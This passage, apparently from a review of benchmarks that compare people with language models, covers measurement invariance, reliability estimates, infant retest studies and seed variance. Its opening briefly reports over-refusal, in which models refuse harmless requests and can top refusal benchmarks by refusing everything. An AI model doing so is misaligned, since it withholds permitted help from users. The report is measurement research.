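| Capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

A model can score well on refusal benchmarks by refusing everything, so over-refusal benchmarks test whether it turns down harmless requests. The check worked as it should here, since models that scored well on one kind of benchmark tended to score badly on the other, and a single ability predicted the answers relatively poorly.

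A shared format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did, with weights of 0.275 and 0.138. The formats were multiple choice, free answers graded by exact matching, and free answers graded by a language model. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language model as grader, the weight of a shared format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted a higher correlation.

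The method can also reveal problems with individual benchmarks. BBQ, for example, is a set of questions about social stereotypes. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable". A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Consistent with this, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

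A general ability that helps on nearly everything could explain much of the poor discrimination, and Desai and colleagues did not control for it. They also tested no people, so their results concern only differences between models. A benchmark could pass all of these checks among models and still measure something different in people.

### The same ability, the same chance of success

To compare the two groups directly, researchers need a property called measurement invariance. It is easiest to state for single items. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, treats the chance of a correct answer as a function of the test-taker's ability and the item's features. In the simplest version, which Desai and colleagues also used, an item has only one feature, its difficulty:

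P(correct | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the ability and b the difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises as ability exceeds difficulty. The item is invariant if membership of a group makes no further difference:

P(correct | θ, person) = P(correct | θ, machine) for every θ.

This is a special case of a definition by Meredith (1993), which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group among test-takers of equal ability. Groups may still differ in average ability, but test-takers with the same ability must have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever group they belong to.

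Take an invented written test of English word knowledge with 20 items. Most ask what a word means, but one asks whether "bough" rhymes with "cow" or with "cough". People can say the words to themselves. A small model that has learned only from text has never heard them, and the spelling points to the wrong answer. Suppose the item's difficulty is −1 for people and +1 for such models:

| Ability θ | Person's chance | Machine's chance |
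|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 12% |
| 0 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |

A person and a machine that know the same number of word meanings have very different chances of getting the rhyme item right, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. One such item hardly changes the total, but if ten of the 20 were like it, a machine with an ability of 0 would score on average 4.6 points below an equally able person. Differences can also cancel out. If the test had ten rhymes and ten rare technical terms, the machine might gain on the terms what it lost on the rhymes, and the two totals would match although they reflected different kinds of knowledge.

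The calculation assumes that the ability is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the remaining items, which must work alike in both groups. Researchers cannot fully confirm this, however much data they collect. If every item were two units harder for machines, θ − b would be the same as if the machines were two units less able, and the scores would be identical. An awkward task interface could easily have this effect. Item analysis finds items that stand out from the rest, so a handicap that applies to all of them looks like low ability.

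Test designers often delete items that work differently for groups of equal ability, such as men and women. In a comparison of people with machines this can be a mistake, because such items may reveal the differences the benchmark is meant to detect. Whether to delete them depends on the construct being measured. An item about rhyme does not belong in a test of word meanings, but it is a good item in a test of everything a speaker knows about a word. In that second test, the machine's failure on the item is real, and the mistake is to describe word knowledge as a single ability. The extent to which the same items are difficult for children and models is therefore useful evidence in itself.

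### Questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran several checks on three established questionnaires. These measure sexism, racism and moral values with questions such as how far a person agrees with a statement. They gave the questionnaires to 17 language models and treated each model as one individual.

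They began with reliability, measured as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change that should not matter:

- Rewording the items: mostly passed. The researchers had 150 Americans answer both versions, and most models were about as consistent as these people. The clearest exceptions were two small models on the racism test.
- Ending the prompt with a question mark in place of a colon: mostly passed. Most models kept at least 75% of their answers.
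- Reversing the order of the answer options: failed. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test, and Llama 3.1 8B 28% on the racism test. Earlier studies had found that this change has little or no effect on people.

The tests passed the check of convergent validity, since scores correlated across the models in the directions that theory and human data predict. Racism correlated positively with sexism (0.47), respect for authority correlated positively with "benevolent" sexism (0.43), and concern for fairness correlated negatively with hostile sexism (−0.37). Benevolent sexism is the view that women are pure and need protection.

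The questionnaires failed on ecological validity, which means agreement with behaviour in realistic situations. The researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving house, and advise on moral dilemmas. If the questionnaires worked, a model with a high sexism score should write more sexist letters. But the correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive or negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low for sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness, a pattern that can hurt female applicants.

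Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people set off a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not. This would also explain how the tests could pass one validity check and fail the other. All the questionnaires use the same format, so a model that answers every sensitive question cautiously will look consistently unprejudiced, which is the shared-format problem from the correlation table. The convergent evidence is also thin, because with 17 models a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with true values from about 0 to nearly 0.8. The behavioural evidence is limited too, because each construct had only one task.

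These questionnaires rely on what test-takers report about themselves, and a model can report an attitude it doesn't have. Cognitive tests sample the behaviour itself, as when a model has to tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one. The failure on ecological validity is therefore weak evidence about tests of grammar or physics, but the failure on answer order matters for any test with fixed options.

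### Whether to use human tests at all

Some researchers conclude from findings like these that AI should be evaluated with its own tests instead of human ones. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares using a human test on a language model to using a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died.

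Their case rests on how psychologists build tests. A psychologist starts from a theory of a human trait, writes items for a specific population, such as English-speaking adults, and keeps the items that fit the theory in a sample from that population. A language model does not belong to the population, so the items may not relate to the trait in the same way for it. Without that shared relation, called measurement invariance, equal scores do not indicate equal traits. The trait itself may not exist in a machine, or may take another form, since theories of personality describe creatures with bodies and social lives.

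Sühr and colleagues add that many studies could hardly have produced a negative result. Personality tests ask how much the respondent agrees with each statement, on a scale from 1 to 5, and reverse the scoring for some statements. A program that answers "4" to everything scores 4 on a normal item and 2 on a reversed one, which averages to 3. In one human reference sample, the averages for the five main traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66. A program with no personality can therefore score within the human range, and if it scores outside that range, the researcher can always say that it has a different personality.

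The argument about equal scores is strong when applied to a benchmark like Dupoux's. An overlap between a child's and a model's results matters because it suggests that they have learned the same thing, and that inference needs evidence that the items work the same way in both. The argument about populations is weaker because, unlike the meaning of an IQ score, the answer to whether an object can vanish behind a screen does not depend on a reference group. The proposed remedy, tests made only for AI, would provide no human scores for comparison. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparisons with people can be informative about what models can do, but they object to treating the scores as measurements of human traits without validating the test again.

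Others have tried to do that validation. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave 248 people and four language models a 13-item questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations. It asks whether the recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying there. To get varied answers, the researchers ran each model 500 times, each time starting with a random answer to a random question and having the model answer the rest based on its previous answers. The items grouped together as the theory predicts in people and in every model except LLaMA-2. In all five groups, higher ratings for usefulness and ease of use went with a stronger intention to buy, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the results carry over between models and people.

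The sizes of these relations tell a different story. The weights below show how strongly each rating predicts the intention to buy when the other is held constant:

| Group | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

Ease of use counted about three times as much as usefulness for people, while usefulness counted more for every model. Positive weights may be enough to support a claim that the models have picked up a rough theory of shoppers, but a benchmark for comparison also needs the sizes of the weights to agree, which they don't here. Another weakness is that the 500 runs are not 500 individuals. A model that sees its earlier answers may stay consistent with them and so produce the neat pattern that the check counts as success. Revalidation is possible in principle,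 but it has to compare people and models with each other, not just check that each group passes the usual thresholds.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, avoid the choice between keeping human tests and dropping them. On the account they adopt, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test, so the same benchmark can support one conclusion and fail to support another. They write the argument as

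measurement ∧ assumptions → conclusion,

where ∧ means "and". A researcher states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, gathers evidence for and against them, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

Suppose that nine-month-olds and a model both favour normal word order over scrambled order in 60% of sentence pairs, and a researcher wants to conclude that they know the same amount about English word order. This assumes that both responses depend on word order, but the infants heard recordings, in which scrambling may also have disturbed the melody, while the model read text. It also assumes that the pairs are equally demanding for both. The researcher can check the effect of melody by flattening it in new recordings. Checking the second assumption requires results for each pair, and infants rarely sit still long enough to provide them. Without that evidence,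 the researcher can still conclude that the infants and the model respond to scrambling in these sentences at a similar rate, but not that they have the same knowledge.

This approach suits a benchmark for comparison best, because it allows human tests and makes explicit what a match between scores depends on. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply it to image recognition, weather forecasts and predictions of young people's lives, but none of these cases involves checking whether a test works the same way in two kinds of test-taker. Anyone who compares people with machines has to add that assumption to the list. The framework also sets no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so a lenient researcher and a strict one could follow the same four steps and disagree about whether the model has passed.

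## Estimating reliability in people

People who know the right answer to a valid item sometimes get it wrong because they are distracted or press the wrong key. Different kinds of noise affect Dupoux's two estimates of reliability in people, agreement between individuals and agreement between sessions, so a test can score high on one and low on the other.

### Agreement between people

The simplest estimate is percent agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same answer. It makes tests with few options look better than they are, because two people who guess between two sentences will agree half the time. A widely used coefficient, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance:

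κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two people each accept 90 of 100 sentences and give the same answer on 84. If their answers were unrelated, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is only 0.11. If each had accepted 50 sentences, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84 matches would give a kappa of 0.68. Kappas from two tests are therefore hard to compare unless the mix of answers is similar.

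When many people judge each item, researchers can also estimate how stable each item's average judgment is. They randomly split the people into two groups, average each group's answers item by item, and correlate the two lists of averages. This split-half correlation rises with the number of people because individual errors and quirks average out. It is the right estimate when a model has to reproduce which items people find hard, and it sets the noise ceiling, which is the limit on how closely any model can match the data.

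Psychologists also use the term "split-half reliability" when they split the items instead of the people. *The reliability of the serial reaction time task* defines this kind as how consistently a test ranks people across subsets of its items within one session. A researcher might score each person separately on the odd and even items and correlate the two sets of scores. A high correlation suggests that the items measure the same thing, which psychologists call internal consistency.

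Agreement can also be low because people really differ, not because of measurement error. In parts of Scotland and the American Midwest, people say "the car needs washed", which many other English speakers reject. If half of a group accepts the sentence and half rejects it, two people picked at random will agree only about half the time, even if each person always gives the same answer. To distinguish this from noise, researchers have to ask the same people again. If individuals repeat their earlier answers, there is no single human answer for a model to match, so researchers have to compare the model with one dialect group or with the whole spread of answers.

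### Testing the same people twice

An ordinary correlation between two sessions ignores any change that affects everyone equally. Suppose three people score 50, 60 and 70, and a week later, thanks to practice, 60, 70 and 80. The correlation is a perfect 1, although nobody got the same score twice. Hedge and colleagues used a form of the intraclass correlation (ICC) that counts such a shift against the test:

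ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

In the example, the variance between people is 100, the variance between sessions is 50 and the error variance is 0, so the ICC is 0.67. Researchers can ignore the practice effect if they only want to rank people, but not if they use a benchmark to compare the actual scores of people and machines, because the human score depends on the session it comes from.

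The interval between sessions matters too. If it is short, people may remember their answers, and if it is long, their ability may have changed. *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology* recommends measuring both internal consistency and test-retest reliability where possible, since each reveals problems that the other does not:

| Estimate | What lowers it | What leaves it unchanged |
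|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | Slips, unclear items, real differences between people | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| Split-half, dividing the people | The same, when few people judge each item | Mistakes that everyone makes |
| Split-half, dividing the items | Slips, items that measure something else | A bad day that affects the whole session |
| Test-retest (ICC) | Slips, bad days, practice, real change | A habit present in both sessions, such as misreading the instructions |

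Infant studies often report another coefficient, the agreement between coders who measure how long an infant looks at something. In *Learning and generalizing non-adjacent dependencies in 18-month-olds*, the looking times measured by two coders correlated at 0.958. The timing was therefore accurate, but the same infants might still have looked for much longer or shorter the next day.

### Lengthening a test

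Longer tests are more reliable because random errors partly cancel. If a test becomes k times as long, with new items of the same kind, the differences between people's true totals grow k-fold and their variance k²-fold. The error variance grows only k-fold. If r is the original reliability, the new one is

r_k = k²r / (k²r + k(1 − r)) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For a 20-item test with a reliability of 0.20, extended to 400 items, k is 20 and the result is (20 × 0.20) / (1 + 19 × 0.20) = 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. The gains shrink as the test grows:

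| Items | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 0.50 |
| 160 | 0.67 |
| 320 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.83 |

Researchers also use the formula to correct split-half correlations, since each half is half as long as the full test. A correlation of 0.50 between the halves implies a reliability of 0.67 for the full test.

The formula assumes that the added items are as good as the old ones and that people do not tire. It also assumes that errors on different items are unrelated, but a bad day can lower a person's scores on many items at once. Suppose that people's stable abilities have a variance of 4 and their day-to-day fluctuations a variance of 1. The correlation between scores from two different days then cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80, however many items people answer in each session. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested over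 250 people across several days. Reliability rose with the number of trials, but some measures may need data from more than one session to reflect a stable trait.

### Robust effects that cannot rank people

The reliability paradox arises because the variance between people enters two formulas in opposite places. It is in the numerator of the ICC, so an effect that nearly everyone shows equally is useless for ranking individuals. In the usual test of whether an average effect differs from zero, it is in the denominator:

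t = average effect / (standard deviation of the effect / √number of people)

A larger variance therefore makes the average effect harder to establish.

Hedge and colleagues measured how much this matters in seven well-known tasks. Two groups of about 50 students took four of the tasks, and another group of 40 took the other three. Everyone returned about three weeks later. The table lists one effect from each task:

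| Effect | ICC |
|---|---|
| Responding to a letter one should ignore (go/no-go) | 0.76 and 0.76 |
| Faster responses where an arrow has pointed (Posner) | 0.70 |
| Slower colour naming when the word names another colour (Stroop) | 0.60 and 0.66 |
| Slower responses when neighbouring arrows point the other way (flanker) | 0.40 and 0.57 |
| Time needed to cancel a response (stop-signal) | 0.36 and 0.49 |
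| Faster left-hand responses to small numbers and right-hand responses to large ones (SNARC) | 0.22 |
| Faster responses to a large letter than to the small letters that form it (Navon) | 0 |

The Navon effect is the extreme case. It was highly robust and about equally large in both sessions, but a student's effect in one session did not help predict their effect in the other. The same students' scores on an impulsivity questionnaire had ICCs between 0.70 and 0.91, so the students did differ in ways that a test could measure consistently.

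These coefficients are themselves uncertain. Removing one unusual participant lowered the Posner figure from 0.70 to 0.56.

Most of the effects are differences between two conditions, and subtraction removes much of what distinguishes people. In one group, response times in the two main flanker conditions had ICCs of 0.74 and 0.66, but the difference between them had an ICC of only 0.40. If both conditions have the same variance and reliability r, correlate at c, and have unrelated errors, the reliability of the difference is

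r_difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two conditions each have a reliability of 0.80 and correlate at 0.70, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.33. This affects shared benchmarks because many infant tests score the difference in looking time between two kinds of stimulus.

Better-designed tasks can reduce the problem. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes a flanker task and a task combining Stroop with another conflict test, both changed to make people process the conflicting information. Each task gave reliable estimates for individuals in fewer than 100 trials.

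### Comparing averages and comparing individuals

Comparing averages requires precise averages, which a test can provide with enough participants even if it cannot rank them. If nine-month-olds get 60% of items right on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 4 points with 25 infants and 1 point with 400. This is true however little of the spread in scores reflects real differences between infants.

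Comparing individuals requires test-retest reliability. If a researcher wants to know whether infants who hear more speech score higher, noise in either measure will weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A true correlation of 0.50 between measures with reliabilities of 0.20 and 0.80 will appear as about 0.20. Hedge and colleagues applied the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation between errors on the go/no-go task and stopping times on the stop-signal task. The correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.90, which would mean that the two tasks rank people almost identically. They offered this only as an illustration, because the correction relies on reliabilities that are themselves estimates.

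Poor reliability can distort even a comparison of averages if researchers express the gap in standard deviations. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that random error leaves the expected raw gap between two predefined groups unchanged, but spreads out the scores in each group:

observed standardised gap = true standardised gap × √reliability

With a reliability of 0.25, a true gap of one standard deviation appears as half a standard deviation. The formula assumes that both groups have the same reliability. If reliability is 0.80 for adults and 0.20 for infants, but their true scores vary equally, the more general version in the same article gives an observed gap of 0.57 standard deviations. A benchmark should therefore report the raw difference between people and machines with its margin of error, as well as any overlap between individual scores.

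### One judge or a majority

Researchers who combine several people's answers get a different human baseline. If each of three judges is right with probability p and they err independently, their majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.89 this is 0.705 + 0.261, or about 97%. Two-thirds of the errors have disappeared, although nobody has become better at the task.

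BLiMP, the benchmark of grammatical minimal pairs, has human baselines for both individuals and majorities. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge each of five pairs from each of the 67 sets, for a total of 6,700 judgments. Individuals chose the sentence labelled correct 88.6% of the time, and the majority chose it in 96.4% of pairs. If 20 judges with the same individual accuracy erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

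The errors were therefore not independent. Most people did not choose the official answer on about 12 of the 335 pairs, which make up the missing 3.6%. This could happen if, to use invented figures, each judge were right 91% of the time on 323 ordinary pairs and 30% of the time on the other 12. The individual average would then be about 89%, and the majority would be right on about 96% of the pairs, close to the real figures. Adding judges would cancel out individual errors on the ordinary pairs but make the majority even more certain to reject the official answers on the other 12. Some of those answers may be wrong, as Tang and Qu's re-examination of the human judgments also suggests, and others may be right only in some dialects.

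The choice of baseline can determine whether a model scores above or below people. GPT-2's score of 81.5% is 7 points below the individual baseline and 15 below the majority baseline, but a model that scored 92% would fall between the two. The individual baseline is the fairer comparison for a model of one speaker, although it includes the lapses of people who earned 25 cents for five judgments. The majority baseline is better for finding out which sentences a community accepts. Bazin and colleagues observe that models trained on child-sized amounts of text generally fall short of people on grammar benchmarks, but the size of that gap depends on which baseline is used.

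Selecting which sets to keep also raised the human scores somewhat. Warstadt and colleagues kept a set only if the majority agreed with the labels on at least four of its five sampled pairs, and this rule excluded two sets.

Human baselines for particular kinds of grammar are less certain than the overall figure. On ellipsis, the omission of words that the context supplies, GPT-2 scored 86.6% and people 85.0%. The human figure comes from about 200 judgments, so its margin of error is roughly 5 points even if all the judgments were independent. This margin is too wide to show that the model did better than people.

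### Whether linguists' judgments replicate

The labels in grammar tests ultimately rest on linguists' judgments, which often began as the intuition of one author and a few colleagues. Dupoux cites Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013) for his figure that 97% of textbook judgments replicate, but that study sampled a journal, not textbooks. It tested 296 English data points from articles published in *Linguistic Inquiry* between 2001 and 2010 on 936 people without training in linguistics. The results agreed with the published judgments 95% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 points.

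The earlier textbook study, by Sprouse and Almeida (2012), tested 469 data points from David Adger's *Core Syntax* on 440 people and found that at least 98% replicated. Dupoux's 97% lies between the two results, and his conclusion that these judgments are dependable still holds. The lower figure for journal articles is unsurprising, since textbooks favour clear examples and research articles often rely on subtle ones, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true rates could be the same.

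Both studies concern group results, such as whether people on average rate one kind of sentence above another, so a contrast can replicate even if a sizeable minority of speakers disagrees with it. The high replication rates support using the labels to test whether a model's results match most speakers' judgments, but a typical person might still fail some items.

### Retesting infants

Infants are much harder to measure. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* mentions their short, unpredictable attention spans and small range of behaviours.

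Few studies had checked whether infants' looking times are stable when Cristia, Seidl and colleagues (2016), in *Test–Retest Reliability in Infant Speech Perception Tasks*, combined data from three laboratories. The laboratories had independently run 12 experiments in which infants took the same speech test twice, usually one to three days apart and at most 18. The infants first heard one sound, word or kind of phrase repeatedly, and then heard familiar and new material. Each infant's score was

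(looking time for new − looking time for familiar) / (looking time for new + looking time for familiar)

It runs from −1, a complete preference for the familiar, to +1, a complete preference for the new. Cristia and colleagues added the one comparable published study, by Houston and colleagues (2007), for a total of 409 pairs of scores:

| Test | Laboratory | Infants | Test-retest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
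| Vowel change | A | 58 | 0.31 |
| Vowel change | B | 17 | 0.06 |
| Consonant change | A | 89 | −0.23 |
| Consonant change | B | 10 | −0.32 |
| Word change, 6 months | A | 30 | 0.28 |
| Word change, 9 months | A | 18 | −0.17 |
| Word change, 11 months | A | 17 | 0.36 |
| Recognising a word, 6 months | B | 30 | 0.43 |
| Recognising a word, 7.5 months | C | 40 | −0.02 |
| Recognising a word, 9–10 months | C | 40 | −0.41 |
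| Recognising a word, 11 months | C | 40 | 0.05 |
| Well-formed and ill-formed phrases | B | 10 | −0.17 |
| Word change with video, 9 months | Houston | 10 | 0.70 |

The weighted average correlation was 0.065, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.25. Houston's seemingly encouraging 0.70 came from 10 infants, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.92.

In Laboratory A's word tests, each age group clearly preferred the new word on both days, with average effects of about 0.9 to 1.3 standard deviations. The tests showed convincingly that infants as a group can hear the difference, yet the correlations for individual infants ranged from −0.17 to 0.36. This is another example of the reliability paradox, in tests with far fewer trials than adults complete.

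The negative correlations are puzzling, since pure noise should give values around zero. Chance could explain some of them, but the largest experiment, with 89 infants, had a negative correlation whose confidence interval excluded zero. Another laboratory also got a negative value for the same pair of consonants, so Cristia and colleagues were inclined to believe the result. Infants who noticed the new sound on the first day may have remembered it, so that it was no longer new to them in the second session.

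A later and larger study found a similar result. *Limited evidence of test-retest reliability in infant-directed speech preference* (Schreiner, Zettersten and colleagues, 2024) retested 158 infants from several laboratories on their preference for baby talk over speech to adults. The correlation between sessions was 0.09, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25. The preference itself is well established. *Evidence for Infant-directed Speech Preference Is Consistent Across Large-scale, Multi-site Replication* (Zettersten, Cox and colleagues, 2024) found it both in a multi-laboratory study and in a meta-analysis of the earlier literature.

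Such low values limit how well an infant's score can predict anything else. Koile and Cristia (2021) point out in *Toward Cumulative Cognitive Science* that a measure's correlation with another variable cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. For a reliability of 0.065 that limit is about 0.25, and at the top of the confidence interval it is only 0.50.

This helps to explain why the preference for baby talk did not predict later vocabulary in *Testing the relationship between preferences for infant directed speech and vocabulary development* (2024), which covered 341 children at 18 months and 327 at 24 months in 21 laboratories. If the true correlation were 0.30, and the reliability were 0.09 for the preference score and 0.90 for the vocabulary measure, the expected observed correlation would be only about 0.09. A study of 341 children would fail to detect a correlation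 that small more often than not.

### Remedies for infant tests

More trials would help in principle, but infants would need to complete too many. Many of the experiments that Cristia and colleagues combined had 14 test trials. If 14 trials give a reliability of 0.065, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that reaching 0.80 would take roughly 800 trials, about 58 times as many. Even with a starting reliability of 0.25, it would take 168. No infant will sit through that many in one visit, and the child's abilities would change if the trials were spread over several weeks.

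Researchers can also include only infants who completed enough usable trials. When Schreiner and colleagues tightened this requirement, the test-retest correlation rose, but the sample shrank considerably. The remaining infants may also be unusually calm or attentive, so a model that matches their scores may not match those of other children.

Meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to larger ones. It can show whether a low correlation is typical or specific to one laboratory, and whether some methods work better than others. In the data of Cristia and colleagues, about 65% of the variation between experiments was not due to chance. The procedure, the kind of speech and the laboratory did not explain it, although a real pattern could easily go undetected in 13 small studies. An exploratory analysis found stronger correlations when infants returned within nine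 days, so a short interval between tests may improve reliability.

Averaging correlations also loses information about individual infants. Three of the 13 studies had tested the same infants at different ages, but the meta-analysis treated them as separate groups. Koile and Cristia recommend fitting a single model to every infant's scores where the raw data are available, because such a model can account for these overlaps. Older studies often lack those data, so Koile and Cristia also tried a hybrid method that fills the gaps with scores simulated from the published averages.

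Dupoux suggested pooling infants across laboratories and testing them remotely at home. ManyBabies, a consortium of more than 800 researchers, has since tested thousands of infants in over 200 laboratories. Larger samples make the average for an age group more precise but do not make any one infant's score more reliable.

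## Estimating reliability in machines

Testing a person twice shows how much their answers vary between occasions. Retesting a machine is often uninformative, because a language model that computes the probabilities of two sentences will compute the same probabilities each time, so its scores on identical items agree perfectly. The scores of an untrained network with random weights would also agree perfectly, even on a test that measures nothing.

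Dupoux therefore suggested sampling over a machine's initial parameters, the random weights that a network has before it learns anything. Researchers train the same learner several times from different initial weights and see how far the results agree. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a trained model from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the training data, the method for setting the initial weights and the training objective. A theory of how infants learn language concerns a procedure, but a researcher who tests a single trained model cannot tell whether its success comes from the procedure or from a lucky set of initial weights.

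### Separating seeds, items and residuals

Dupoux gave no formula, but a standard method from psychometrics suits the purpose:

1. Fix the architecture, the training data and the training settings.
2. Train several instances, each from a different seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices.
3. Give all the instances the same items.
4. Split the variance of the scores into parts for seeds, items and whatever remains.

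In the invented example below, three instances take a test of four minimal pairs. Each score is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. A positive score means a correct choice, and a higher score means a stronger preference for the grammatical sentence.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
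| Seed B | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Seed C | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The method assumes that

score = overall mean + seed effect + item effect + residual.

Seed A averages 1 above the overall mean of 4, and item 1 averages 3 above it, so the expected score for this combination is 8. The actual score is 9, which leaves a residual of 1. The next step is to calculate a mean square for each source of variation:

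seeds: 4 × (1² + 0² + 1²) / 2 = 4

items: 3 × (3² + 1² + 1² + 3²) / 3 = 20

residuals: 8 / 6 = 1.33

In the last line, 8 is the sum of the 12 squared residuals and 6 is (3 − 1) × (4 − 1). The seed and item means also contain some residual variation, which we subtract:

seed variance = (4 − 1.33) / 4 = 0.67

item variance = (20 − 1.33) / 3 = 6.22

residual variance = 1.33

Items account for 76% of the total, residuals for 16% and seeds for 8%. The reliability of the four-item test for ranking the instances is

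0.67 / (0.67 + 1.33/4) = 0.67,

and by the Spearman-Brown formula, 20 such items would raise it to 0.91. To find out whether the instances find the same items difficult, we need a different ratio, 6.22 / (6.22 + 1.33) = 0.82. One instance's pattern of difficulty is therefore a good guide to another's.

A researcher who only wants the procedure's average score needs the standard error of that average. It is 0.58 for a claim about just these four items, but 1.37 for a claim about all items of the same kind, because another four might be easier or harder. Training more instances would shrink the first figure towards zero but barely change the second.

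These calculations assume that the seeds and items are random samples, that their effects are additive, and that the residuals are uncorrelated and about equally large. The residuals are not equally large when answers are scored right or wrong, because an item that every instance gets right has no residual variation. In people, residuals may reflect slips. A deterministic model makes no slips, so its residuals reflect only consistent quirks, such as item 1 always being unusually easy for seed A.

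Three instances are also far too few in practice. If scores follow a bell curve, then with five instances the true standard deviation across seeds could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and with 25 it could be from 0.8 to 1.4 times.

### Lucky seeds

For right-or-wrong items, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, derived a formula that doesn't need equal residuals:

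seed variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of instances' average scores − (1/n²) × sum of item variances]

Here n is the number of items, and an item's variance is its variance across instances. For the table above, the formula gives 4/3 × (1 − 8/16) = 0.67, the same as before.

Jordan applied the formula to an experiment that trained a small image classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. Each trained instance was tested on classifying the 10,000 small pictures in the CIFAR-10 test set. After 64 passes through the training data, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst instances were 1.4 points apart. By the formula's estimate, real differences between instances had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, and the rest of the variation came from the particular pictures in the test.

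The reliability of this 10,000-item test across instances is only about 0.05. After four passes, when the instances still differed in how much they had learned, the standard deviation was 0.56 points for observed scores and 0.52 for true scores, which gives a reliability of 0.86. Since the test was the same both times, the low reliability is due to the 60,000 classifiers having nearly the same ability, rather than to a bad test.

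Jordan also split the test into two halves. The fully trained instances that scored in the top quarter on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. When a researcher trains many instances and reports the best one, its lead over the others is therefore mostly luck, at least on a test that resembles the training data.

### Five meanings of "repeated runs"

Articles on machine learning often report an average over several runs without saying what changed between them. Five kinds of repetition are common, and they correspond to different human estimates:

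| What changes | What the variation reflects | Nearest human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | The learner's starting point | Agreement between people with the same upbringing |
| Order of the training data | The sequence of experience | Agreement between people who had the same experiences in a different order |
| Training data | The particular experience | Agreement between people who grew up in different homes |
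| Answers sampled from one trained model | Randomness in responding | Asking one person the same question again |
| Wording of the prompt | The phrasing of the task | Giving one person two versions of a test |

Most experiments change the initial weights and the data order together, and attempts to separate their effects have produced conflicting results. Jordan reports that two groups found the initial weights more important, while another found the order more important. Summers and Dinneen (2021) attribute the conflict to the sensitivity of training. They found that changing a single bit in the initial weights produces as much disagreement between instances as changing everything. Jordan replicated this result, although it depended on how long training lasted. If it holds generally, a researcher can vary either the weights or the order and get a similar estimate.

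A model's score can also vary with its training data. In *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing*, Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues (2021) trained a speech model on one or two languages. They then tested whether two recordings of the same word or sound were closer together in the model's internal space than recordings of different ones. In two simulations, they trained the model on two different sets of recordings, and the error bars include the variation between sets. The model's error rate in distinguishing English "l" and "r" words was 25.5% after training on Japanese alone and 18.6% when a tenth of its training data was English. For a third simulation, they had no second set of Russian recordings, so they retrained the model five times on the same data with new initial weights. The error bars from that simulation therefore cannot show whether the result would hold for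 a learner who heard other speakers.

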